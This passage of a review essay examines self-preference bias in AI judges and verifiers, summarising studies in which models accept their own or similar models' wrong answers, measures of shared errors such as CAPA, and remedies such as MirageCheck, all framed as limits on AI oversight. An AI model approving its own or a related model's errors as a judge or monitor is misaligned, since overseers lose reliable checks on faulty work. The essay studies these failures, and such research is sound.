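The correction can greatly change how the judges rank. On code, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest figure of the eleven judges before correction but no excess after it, while Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest figures before correction and the largest excess after it.

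### What the headline figures count

Different versions of the paper describe the reanalysis's two summary figures differently. In the latest version, 89.6% is the average proportion of measured self-preference that the control explains away. This matches the mean fall across 50 combinations of judge and dataset, leaving out the four for news summaries. The second figure, 51%, is the share of results that remained statistically significant after the correction, or about 28 of all 54 combinations. The conference abstract by Roytburg and colleagues implies that these significant results account for 89.6% of all self-preference, and its lay summary describes true self-preference as absent from 89.6% of reported instances. Neither description fits the detailed results, in which about half of the findings remain significant but the effect is much smaller on average.

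The 89.6% figure also makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is. Where the corrected figure is negative, the fall counts as more than 100%, and capping those cases at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. More importantly, even an unbiased judge that tossed a coin would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, so any sensible control must remove a large part of the starting figure. In the counting example, the judge clearly favours its own answer, yet the measured effect falls by 82%, from 55 to 10. Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference on mathematics fell by 63%, but the model was still 20 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers. The excess in points is therefore a better guide to choosing a judge than the percentage reduction.

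### What survives

The excess is largest in some of the most capable judges. On factual questions, it rises with size in the Qwen family, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for the 72B model. The Llama and Gemma judges follow the same pattern. The earlier finding that stronger models are more stubborn when wrong therefore still holds, at least for factual questions, though the effect is smaller. On mathematics, only the two largest Qwen judges kept a statistically significant excess, and the result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 20 examples.

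But this excess might still reflect quality. The control ensures that both answers are worse than the rival's, but not that they are equally bad. A strong model's wrong solution may contain one slip in otherwise good work, while a weak model's may be nonsense, and a judge could reasonably prefer the former. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only the two models whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's. They regard the results as consistent with their main analysis, but the excess shrank for the judges that had shown the most. Averaged over the three original tasks, it fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B. Only the excess for Qwen2.5-72B is still clearly above zero, and not by much.

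They also tested the effect of shared errors by keeping only the wrong answers that matched the judge's own wrong answer. Each judge's own solution and another model's solution with the same wrong answer were then compared with the same correct solution. If a judge looked only at final answers, this should have removed the excess. Eight of the eleven judges showed no excess, but the same three large models still showed one of 8 to 13 points, well beyond the margin of error. These three must have been responding to something other than the final answer, such as the quality of the working, its familiar wording, or signs that the text was their own. Studies of self-recognition examine that last possibility.

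On news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about 18 to 23 points *less* likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. This undermines the earlier evidence of self-preference on similar material, but it doesn't show that the two models are biased against their own summaries. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, whose summaries can be worse than the rival's and still better than GPT-4's.

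Roytburg and colleagues also retested the benefit of reasoning before a verdict and found it inconsistent. On mathematics, the excess rose for three of five judges, with the largest rise for Qwen2.5-14B, from −2.8 to 18.4 points. On factual questions, it fell for all five. The tests with and without reasoning used different numbers of problems, so these comparisons are rough. They don't contradict the earlier finding that reasoning reduces votes for wrong answers, because a judge that reasons may get better at rejecting both its own mistakes and others' but still reject its own less often.

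A wrong verdict does the same harm to anyone who acts on it, whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a judge cannot tell which answer is right, the remedy is to give it an answer key or more time to reason, or to replace it with a more capable judge.

### Answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to separate ability from bias by looking at cases in which neither answer is better, rather than at a judge's mistakes. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

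Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they gave the same judge pairs of equally good answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target both times. They measured self-preference as the difference between the two rates.

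Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. Seven models did poorly on a separate test in which one answer was clearly better, so their preferences mean little. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were in between. Models that wrote better answers did not judge more fairly.

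The baseline doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues intend it to. Either answer in a pair of other models' answers can be the target, and a judge can consistently choose only one, so the baseline can't exceed 50% on average, whatever the judge's tastes. A judge that always picks the answer with more bullet points, and that uses more of them than any other model, would choose its own answer 100% of the time against a baseline of 50%. It would appear to have a self-preference of 50 points, even though it would treat another model's bullet points the same way. The measure corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but it can't distinguish a preference for one's own work from a preference for that kind of work.

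The answers also may not be equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for counting two answers as equal. Three human experts sorted a set of deliberately difficult cases, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for close calls, but a judge with different standards might see a real difference in quality between answers that GPT-5 and Gemini rate as equal.

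### Can the two studies be reconciled?

The studies by Yang and colleagues and by Roytburg and colleagues both find that self-preference is modest on average once there is a control. Across the 20 models in Yang and colleagues' study, the average is 1.7 points in favour of the judge's own answers. Across the eleven judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested on the three original tasks, the average excess is 2.0 points on mathematics, 4.4 on code and 6.9 on factual questions. In both studies, judges differ widely, and capable judges can still favour their own answers.

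Individual judges' scores do not carry over from one study to the other. Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own answers by 23.3 points on factual questions in Roytburg and colleagues' reanalysis, but favoured other models' answers by 15.1 points in Yang and colleagues' study. The different tasks might explain this reversal, but Llama-3.1-8B also changed direction when both studies drew on the same collection of everyday requests. It favoured its own answers by 5.2 to 14.8 points in the reanalysis, depending on the rival, and other models' answers by 6.0 points in Yang and colleagues' study. The reanalysis compared its inferior answers with other inferior answers, while Yang and colleagues compared its answers with equally rated ones, often from newer models whose style it may have favoured. Self-preference seems to depend on the task and the rivals as well as the judge.

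Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias of four strongly biased models, and sometimes slightly increased it. When two answers are equally good, there is no mistake for reasoning to reveal. It worked better to have the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and to take the majority of these five choices as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

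Many of the judges in these experiments are now old, but newer models also prefer their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. The quality of the work was judged by people rather than against an answer key. The models' preference could have several causes. They might favour their own work in particular, or any report written in the style of a language model. Showing each model another model's inferior report beside the same human work would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

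## Judging solutions from similar and dissimilar models

A model that favours its own wrong answers may also favour similar ones. If so, it should judge closely related models too leniently, and models that have little in common with it less leniently. Researchers have tested this by having many models judge the work of many others, then comparing the verdicts with how similar each judge is to the author. One team measures similarity by counting the answers that two models share, and another by comparing the text of their solutions.

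### A measure of shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure likeness by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement would mislead, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. They therefore subtract the agreement that would occur by chance, and call the result CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

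$$\mathrm{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree if their errors were independent. If the models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and every question has $m$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{m-1}.$$

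The first term covers questions both models get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to pick the same wrong option.

The solver and judge in the earlier calculation of shared errors each answered 80% of a set of five-option questions correctly, so their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. They agreed on 650 of 1,000 questions when their errors were independent, which gives a CAPA of 0, and on 852 when they shared errors, which gives a CAPA of (0.852 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.58. A value of 1 would mean they always gave the same answer, and a negative value would mean they agreed less often than chance predicts. Even unrelated models will usually score above 0, because some questions are hard for everyone.

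The measure can also account for how confident the models are. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Their top answers differ, but their beliefs are almost identical. Goel and colleagues define agreement on a question as the probability that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, which here is about 0.50. The first model would also score only 0.50 against itself, so hesitant models look less alike than confident ones. The main trends also appeared with other measures of agreement, so this oddity probably doesn't explain them.

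### Scores rise with similarity

To test whether judges favour similar models, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions from 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from listed options and once in its own words. From the multiple-choice answers, they calculated the CAPA between each judge and each model it judged. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-text answers correct or wrong without an answer key. The score a judge gave a model was the share of that model's answers it marked correct.

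Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct when they came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% when they came from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

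Much of the 0.84 correlation reflects accuracy. CAPA removes the agreement expected from two models both being right often, but a weak model is still likely to be less similar to a strong judge, and it also deserves a lower score. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which correlate the parts of similarity and score that accuracy does not predict. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma judges. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The scores of the larger Qwen and Llama judges depended less on similarity and followed accuracy more closely than those of the smallest ones.

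The adjustment for accuracy is imperfect because it uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges marked free-text answers. Two models with the same multiple-choice accuracy may not write equally good answers without options to choose from. If the model that writes better answers is also more similar to the judge, part of the partial correlation will reflect the quality of its answers rather than favouritism.

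Goel and colleagues call the preference "affinity bias", after research on recruiters who favour applicants with skills like their own. But the judge in the earlier calculation, which only compares answers with its own, could produce the same result without any affinity. Its score for an author is the share of questions on which the two agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$. Equally accurate authors all have the same $c_{\text{exp}}$, so their scores would rise in a straight line with CAPA and the partial correlation would be 1. The measured correlations are well below that, perhaps because the judges sometimes checked an answer on its merits, and because models don't always give the same answer in both forms. The results show that excluding a model from judging itself doesn't make the judging neutral, but they give no particular reason to think that judges respond to style.

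### Learning from a similar model

Similarity also matters when a model's verdicts become training data. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels questions and a stronger model learns from the labels, including the wrong ones. Yet the student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues repeated this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The students started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, 4.1 points below the supervisors, which were smaller but had already trained on the tasks. Learning from the supervisors' labels raised the students' average accuracy by 7.4 points.

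Student models gained more on tasks where their answers before training were less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. A natural explanation is that a student learns little from labels it would have given anyway, but a supervisor with different knowledge can correct its mistakes.

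To test this explanation, Goel and colleagues also trained each student on correct labels, then looked at the test questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right. The version that had learned only from the supervisor answered 42.2% of these questions correctly. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passing from supervisor to student, but some of it may be chance, since two training runs on different labels will rarely leave a model with exactly the same errors.

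If dissimilar models make better overseers, it matters whether dissimilar models will remain available. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both question sets. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so the trend isn't simply a result of strong models failing only on the hardest questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

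The models on that leaderboard are now old, and the trend may not have continued. But if it has, a judge from another company gives less protection than one might expect, because its errors would overlap more with the solver's just as people become less able to find those errors themselves.

### Checking one's own work, a relative's or a stranger's

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* looks at similarity from a more practical angle, by asking how much a verifier improves a solver. The solver keeps writing solutions to a problem until the verifier accepts one. If most of the accepted solutions are right, the pair will do better than the solver alone. The study measures the benefit as *verifier gain*:

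$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy},$$

where precision is, as before, the share of accepted solutions that are right. In the earlier calculation, the gain was 18.5 points when the two models' errors were independent, and only 6.9 points when they overlapped.

Verifier gain can overestimate the improvement from fresh attempts. Suppose a solver always gets half the problems right and never gets the others right. A perfect verifier has a precision of 100%, which implies a gain of 50 points, but more attempts will never solve the other half. In practice, gain did predict real improvements. The researchers tested 144 solver-verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per problem, and gain corresponded to the actual improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

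The main comparison tested 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families on nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, Sudoku and graduate-level science. Each model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most when a model from another family checked them. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which write long chains of thought, gained almost nothing from checking their own work.

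Stronger solvers were also more likely, as verifiers, to accept wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families. This resembles the earlier finding that some of the most capable judges show the largest excess preference for their own wrong answers.

Some of the difference in gain arises because the three settings involve different solvers. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. With a solver that is right 90% of the time, its gain is 7.7 points. With a solver that is right 50% of the time, its gain is 32.6 points, because there are more errors to remove. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is strong, but its average for other families includes many weaker solvers. The false acceptance rate is better for comparing the settings because the solver's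 accuracy doesn't cap it, though a strong solver's mistakes may still be harder to spot.

The study also labels model families loosely. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so when a Qwen2.5 verifier checks them, the study counts it as coming from a different family even though the models are related. This probably makes the advantage of using a verifier from a different family look smaller than it is.

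### Similarity of text

Family is a crude measure of likeness, so *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also compares the solutions themselves. The researchers used a separate model to turn each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then averaged the similarity between two models' solutions over all the problems, for each of 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families.

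Verifiers tended to accept more wrong solutions from solvers that write like them, both within and between model families. Greater similarity also went with a lower gain between families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

The verifiers very probably read the solvers' written working, so style could have caused this. If they had seen only a final answer, such as 53, they couldn't have responded to the writing, and shared errors would be the obvious explanation. The paper leaves some doubt, because it describes the verifier's input as the problem and the "solver answer". But the verifier's prompt has a slot for the solver's response and includes the question "Is the reasoning sound and logical?", which would make little sense for a bare number. The formal definition also has the verifier judge a solution.

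It is less certain that the verifiers read the reasoning models' full chains of thought. The researchers had those chains, since they searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". If they put the same outputs in the verifiers' prompts, a Qwen3 verifier judging a Qwen3 solution would have seen a familiar method, familiar phrases and often a familiar mistake.

Phrases that suggest self-checking, such as "wait", appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The researchers suggest that a model that checks its work while solving has already caught the errors it can catch, so a second check adds little. This would explain the tiny gains from self-verification even if models don't prefer familiar reasoning. However, writing "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked its work, and incorrect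 reasoning can also contain plenty of backtracking.

Comparing models before and after post-training (the training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant or a reasoning model) gives similar results. Post-training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 solvers by 8.2% and of Qwen3 solvers by 35.4%. When verifying their own solutions, both families then rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more incorrect ones, and their gains from verification fell. They improved at verifying other families' solutions, Qwen3 especially. Better solvers make fewer and subtler errors, which may be enough to explain why they became worse at finding their own.

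Verification helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, and least with questions that depend on specialist or everyday knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, because a person only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. To check a claim about chemistry, a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Similarity between solver and verifier should therefore do the most harm on knowledge questions, where checking an answer means producing it again.

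### When a model meets its own errors

Researchers have to rule out general leniency before attributing a judge's false acceptances to its similarity to the model being judged. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, 14 models each judged feedback that all 14 had written on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school courses. They accepted over 96% of correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of wrong feedback. A judge this lenient will accept most of its own errors even if it has no preference for them.

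*Verification Mirage* separates the two. It tested six fairly small models that can read both images and text, using questions about medical images from five datasets. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. The researchers then collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had each model judge all of them, without telling it which model had written each answer. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance among the resulting 122,364 verdicts was a mistake.

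They analysed the verdicts with a mixed-effects model, a regression that combines fixed differences between groups with random variation among individual items. In simplified form, when verifier $v$ judges an answer by model $g$ from dataset $d$, it is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = a_v + b_g + c_d + s_v \cdot [v = g] + \text{random terms}.$$

Here $a_v$ is the verifier's leniency, $b_g$ is how easily other models accept the author's errors, and $c_d$ adjusts for the dataset. The bracket equals 1 when the verifier wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $s_v$ measures the verifier's extra tendency to accept its own errors. The random terms account for questions and individual answers that mislead all verifiers, and for questions on which a particular verifier accepts almost any answer.

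The quantity $e^{s_v}$ is an odds ratio, and it ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 among the six verifiers. A verifier that would accept a certain wrong answer from another model with probability 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1 of accepting it. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises those odds to about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. An odds ratio of 8.53 raises the probability to 93%.

The researchers also tested whether the models just favour their own answers, right or wrong. They used a smaller set of 1,200 answers, half of them right. The table shows the odds ratios from the main analysis, and then how many percentage points more often each verifier in the smaller set accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

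| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own right answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points larger when those answers were wrong than when they were right. Gemma-4 accounts for much of that difference, and the average for the other five models is about 3 points. It is therefore safer to conclude that the models favour their own answers, right or wrong, than that they especially favour their wrong ones.

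A judge that re-solves each question would behave this way, because it would repeat its own successes as well as its errors. Other experiments in the study also suggest that the models repeat their errors. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the same model solve the question afresh, the new answer matched the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. Under a stricter count, the figure was 75.7%, and only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Hiding the answer prevents a model from simply agreeing with it, but doesn't change the model's perception or knowledge.

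Solving the question again and comparing answers was a worse way to verify than reading the proposed answer. Models accepted 83–95% of wrong answers this way, depending on the dataset, compared with 68–76% when they read the proposed answer. They must therefore have got something from reading it, even if not much, that they didn't get from solving the question again.

Errors also persisted through repeated checking. In one experiment, the solver could revise its answer over five rounds, each time after receiving the verifier's verdict and explanation. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the verifier, while only 1.5–5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the solver changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

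### A check that differs from solving

If a verifier fails because it repeats the solver's work, one remedy is to give it a different and smaller job. *Verification Mirage* proposes one such procedure, MirageCheck. Suppose a model has answered "two" when asked how many masses a scan shows, and has then accepted its own answer. The procedure continues as follows.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. Say that it now answers "one".
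2. Without the image, it turns the disagreement into a neutral question about something visible, such as whether the bright area is one connected region or two separate ones.
3. In a fresh session, it sees the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In a last session, it sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The original acceptance stands only if it picks "two".

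The second answer serves only to identify something in the image that could disprove the first. It doesn't count as a vote, because it would often be wrong too.

Averaged over the six models and five datasets, MirageCheck reduced the false acceptance rate from 73% under ordinary verification to 40%. The best competing method, which has the model describe the image before it sees the proposed answer, reduced it to 59%. (The paper's summary gives the improvement over that method as 14.6 points, but its results table implies 19.4.) Removing any stage made the procedure worse. Without the question about a visible difference, the false acceptance rate on a test subset rose from 53% to 72%.

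With MirageCheck, the verifier also rejects more right answers. The reported averages imply that it accepted about 84% of right answers before and about 62% afterwards. The tradeoff still seems worthwhile because, for solvers that are right 41% of the time (the average here), those rates correspond to a verifier gain of roughly 11 points, up from 3 or 4. Over five rounds of feedback, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3% instead of letting it fall, but it didn't improve the answers.

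A small experiment suggests that the procedure helps because the evidence is relevant, not merely because there is more of it. Five verifiers judged claims about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were correct in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 44% when given the region's true position on the irrelevant axis (such as its height when the question was about left and right), and 57% when given its true position on the relevant axis. Even 57% is low, since the verifiers had practically been told the answer, so these models may have needed more help than larger ones would.

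MirageCheck uses the same model to solve and to check, so the checker's reasoning habits, knowledge and wording are as close to the solver's as possible, yet it approves about half as many wrong answers. The damage from shared errors can therefore be reduced without using a different overseer. When the model can observe the decisive evidence but tends to jump to a conclusion, changing what it checks may be enough. When it lacks the necessary knowledge, a narrower question won't provide it.

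### Judges with a trained character

In all of these studies, models that differ in their habits also differ in what they know. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, instead took language models trained to have different characters and had them judge the same stories, a task with no right answer.

The judge's character affected its scores for identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judges were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family. A judge's character can affect its scores without making it favour similar models. For example, a harsh judge might score every story low, including its own, which would lower all the scores without changing the ranking of authors.

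Stories are very different from solutions to mathematics problems, and a character isn't the same as a habit of reasoning. Still, Garg's result is evidence against the idea that any sort of similarity produces strong favouritism. It fits better with the view that the large effects in the other studies come from judges and authors sharing false beliefs.

Garg ran the experiment because other researchers had found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data does. This finding also complicates the case for using dissimilar models as overseers. If a closely related model shares some of this advantage, it might be the best monitor of what the first model is about to do, but also the most likely to share its values and blind spots.

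### What counts as similar

CAPA records only which options a model chooses, so it can't distinguish two models that reason alike from two that reach the same wrong option by quite different routes. Embeddings combine a solution's method, wording and conclusion, so they don't isolate similarity in reasoning. The odds ratios for a verifier's own errors don't isolate it either, because a verifier's own solution is identical to itself in every respect.

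Changing the measure may not solve the problem, because each way of reasoning tends to produce its own mistakes. In the opening case, adding two totals can lead to the double counting that gives 53. Testing each number with a program avoids that mistake but can lead to others, such as stopping at 99. Two models that habitually add totals will write similar solutions and share errors. A judge with the same habit may accept 53 because the solution resembles its own reasoning or because it makes the same mistake. In a correlation across existing models, both effects will appear to come from similarity.

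The test suggested earlier needs a judge that shares a solver's errors but not its wording. Such a judge may be hard to find among existing models, since those that learned from similar data are likely to share both. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. They say that to establish a cause, researchers would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody yet knew how to do. Changing the text that the judge reads is easier than changing the models.

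## Changing the wording while keeping the content

If a judge's verdict changes when only the wording of a solution changes, the judge must be responding to something other than the answer. Rewording experiments therefore come closer to isolating style than comparisons between whole models. They built on two 2024 studies that linked judges' preference for their own output to recognizing that output and to predictable wording, though neither study edited any text.

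### Recognition and predictability

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng changed the judging models rather than the text. They showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked separately which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 examples were enough to raise accuracy above 90%. The trained models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them.

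Panickssery and colleagues think that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. As a control, they trained other copies of the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths or vowel counts, or always answering "1". These copies showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers take this as a sign that the training itself did not distort the relationship, but it also means that recognition and preference can change together in models that were not trained to recognise anything.

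The order of the summaries may explain this. Before training, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the two summaries swapped places. A judge that always picks the same position scores 0.5 on both questions once the two orders are averaged. Any training that makes the judge base its choices on the text could move both scores away from 0.5. If it answers both questions by picking the summary it rates higher, the scores will rise and fall together.

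Wataoka and colleagues compared models' judgments with human votes, without changing the judge or the text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among eight models. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the two answers may have been close in quality when it lost.

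For six other models, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by how much more predictable one was than the other. Within these groups, four of the six models favoured their own answers about as often as they favoured other models' answers. Authorship seems to have little effect beyond that of predictability. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of predictable phrasing from that of predictable claims.

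### Swapping two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles and give a short reason for each choice. Each judge then compared its own answer with a rival's. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. They had another model replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms, but left the chosen option and the rival's answer unchanged. In the counting problem, this would be like changing "add the multiples" to "sum the multiples" in a solution that still gives 53.

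After the change, all five main judges chose the rival's correct answer more often. The paper gives exact figures for four other judges.

| Judge | Chose the correct rival, before | Chose the correct rival, after | Recognised own answer, before | Recognised own answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
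| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms probably didn't make the answers worse. Thirty human annotators compared the original and edited versions of 500 answers and found no difference in quality. The judges also reacted much less to the same kind of edit when neither answer was their own. But the edits had only a small effect on how often judges voted for their own answers. Three of the four judges in the table still voted for their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

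Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to reduced self-recognition. Recognition and preference did correlate (0.63) in the cases where the judge was wrong. But Mistral improved the most, even though it hardly ever recognised its own answers before the edit. Familiar wording could explain the results just as well. A model's own text consists largely of words to which it assigns high probability, so swapping in a synonym tends to raise perplexity more for that model than for others. Some detectors of machine-written text work on this principle. The experiment is good evidence that wording affects verdicts, but it doesn't show that the judge has to identify the author.

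The synonyms probably had little self-preference to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were 6.5 and 7.6 points less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for other models'. Only Llama-4-Scout favoured its own, by 6.5 points. Most of the bad votes in this test therefore seem to come from poor judging.

The edits can also turn some of a judge's correct votes into incorrect ones. When Mahbub and Feng made the same edits to answers that the judge had got right, accuracy across all cases rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

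The researchers also tried a deeper change of style on Python exercises. A separate model rewrote incorrect programs written by two Llama judges in a different coding style, for example by turning step-by-step instructions into a single declarative expression. The comments stayed the same, and the researchers discarded any rewritten program whose output differed from the original's. Against each of six rivals, both judges chose the rival's correct program at least as often as before the rewrite. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 55% of cases against GPT-3.5 Turbo, up from 23%, although its recognition of its own code barely changed (from 13.6% to 14.3%). The samples are small, but this edit comes closest to changing how a solution works as well as how it is worded.

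### When the rival sounds like the judge

Mahbub and Feng tested whether judges prefer their own wording by having each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to help the rival, but the judges became better at telling which answer was theirs and voted for their own wrong answers more often.

Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that a judge relies partly on wording and partly on its beliefs. When both answers are written in the same style, they differ only in content, so the judge picks the one it agrees with. This explanation fits the shared-error account and also explains why recognition improved, since a judge can guess that it wrote the answer it agrees with.

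But this explanation is incomplete. If wording and belief had both made the judge favour its own answer, removing the difference in wording should have reduced that preference, but the preference grew. The paraphrase must have made the rival's explanation less convincing. Perhaps the original was clearer, or the judge weakened an argument it disagreed with when restating it. The human check can't rule this out, because it established equal quality only for the synonym swaps. The result is evidence that familiar wording doesn't fully explain the preference, but it is a poor measure of how much belief matters.

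In another test, the judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote a reason for the judge's wrong option, so the judge's own wording supported the answer it had not chosen. The three stronger judges chose the correct option more often. Mahbub and Feng interpret this as the judges having a preference for their own writing that could override their original choice. The two weaker judges became less accurate.

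Both results would also follow if judges preferred the better explanation, since stronger models usually explain an option better than weaker ones do. Ruling this out would require a judge from outside the pair to read the same exchanged reasons. If that judge's preferences shifted by the same amount, the effect would come from the quality of the writing.

### One style for both answers

Instead of giving the rival the judge's style, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, gave both answers a third style. They studied open-ended requests, which have no answer key, so they needed another way to estimate which answers deserved to win. Their solution was the DBG score, the difference between the biased judge and a gold judgment:

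$$\mathrm{DBG} = W_{\text{judge}} - W_{\text{gold}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer, and $W_{\text{gold}}$ is the share in which a panel of three other models votes for that answer. For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two judges without the panel would have suggested that Qwen showed self-preference.

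The panel is more reliable for averages than for single cases. In a check of 100 requests, human annotators gave one model a win rate of 63% and the panel gave it 66%, but the two agreed on only 74 individual verdicts.

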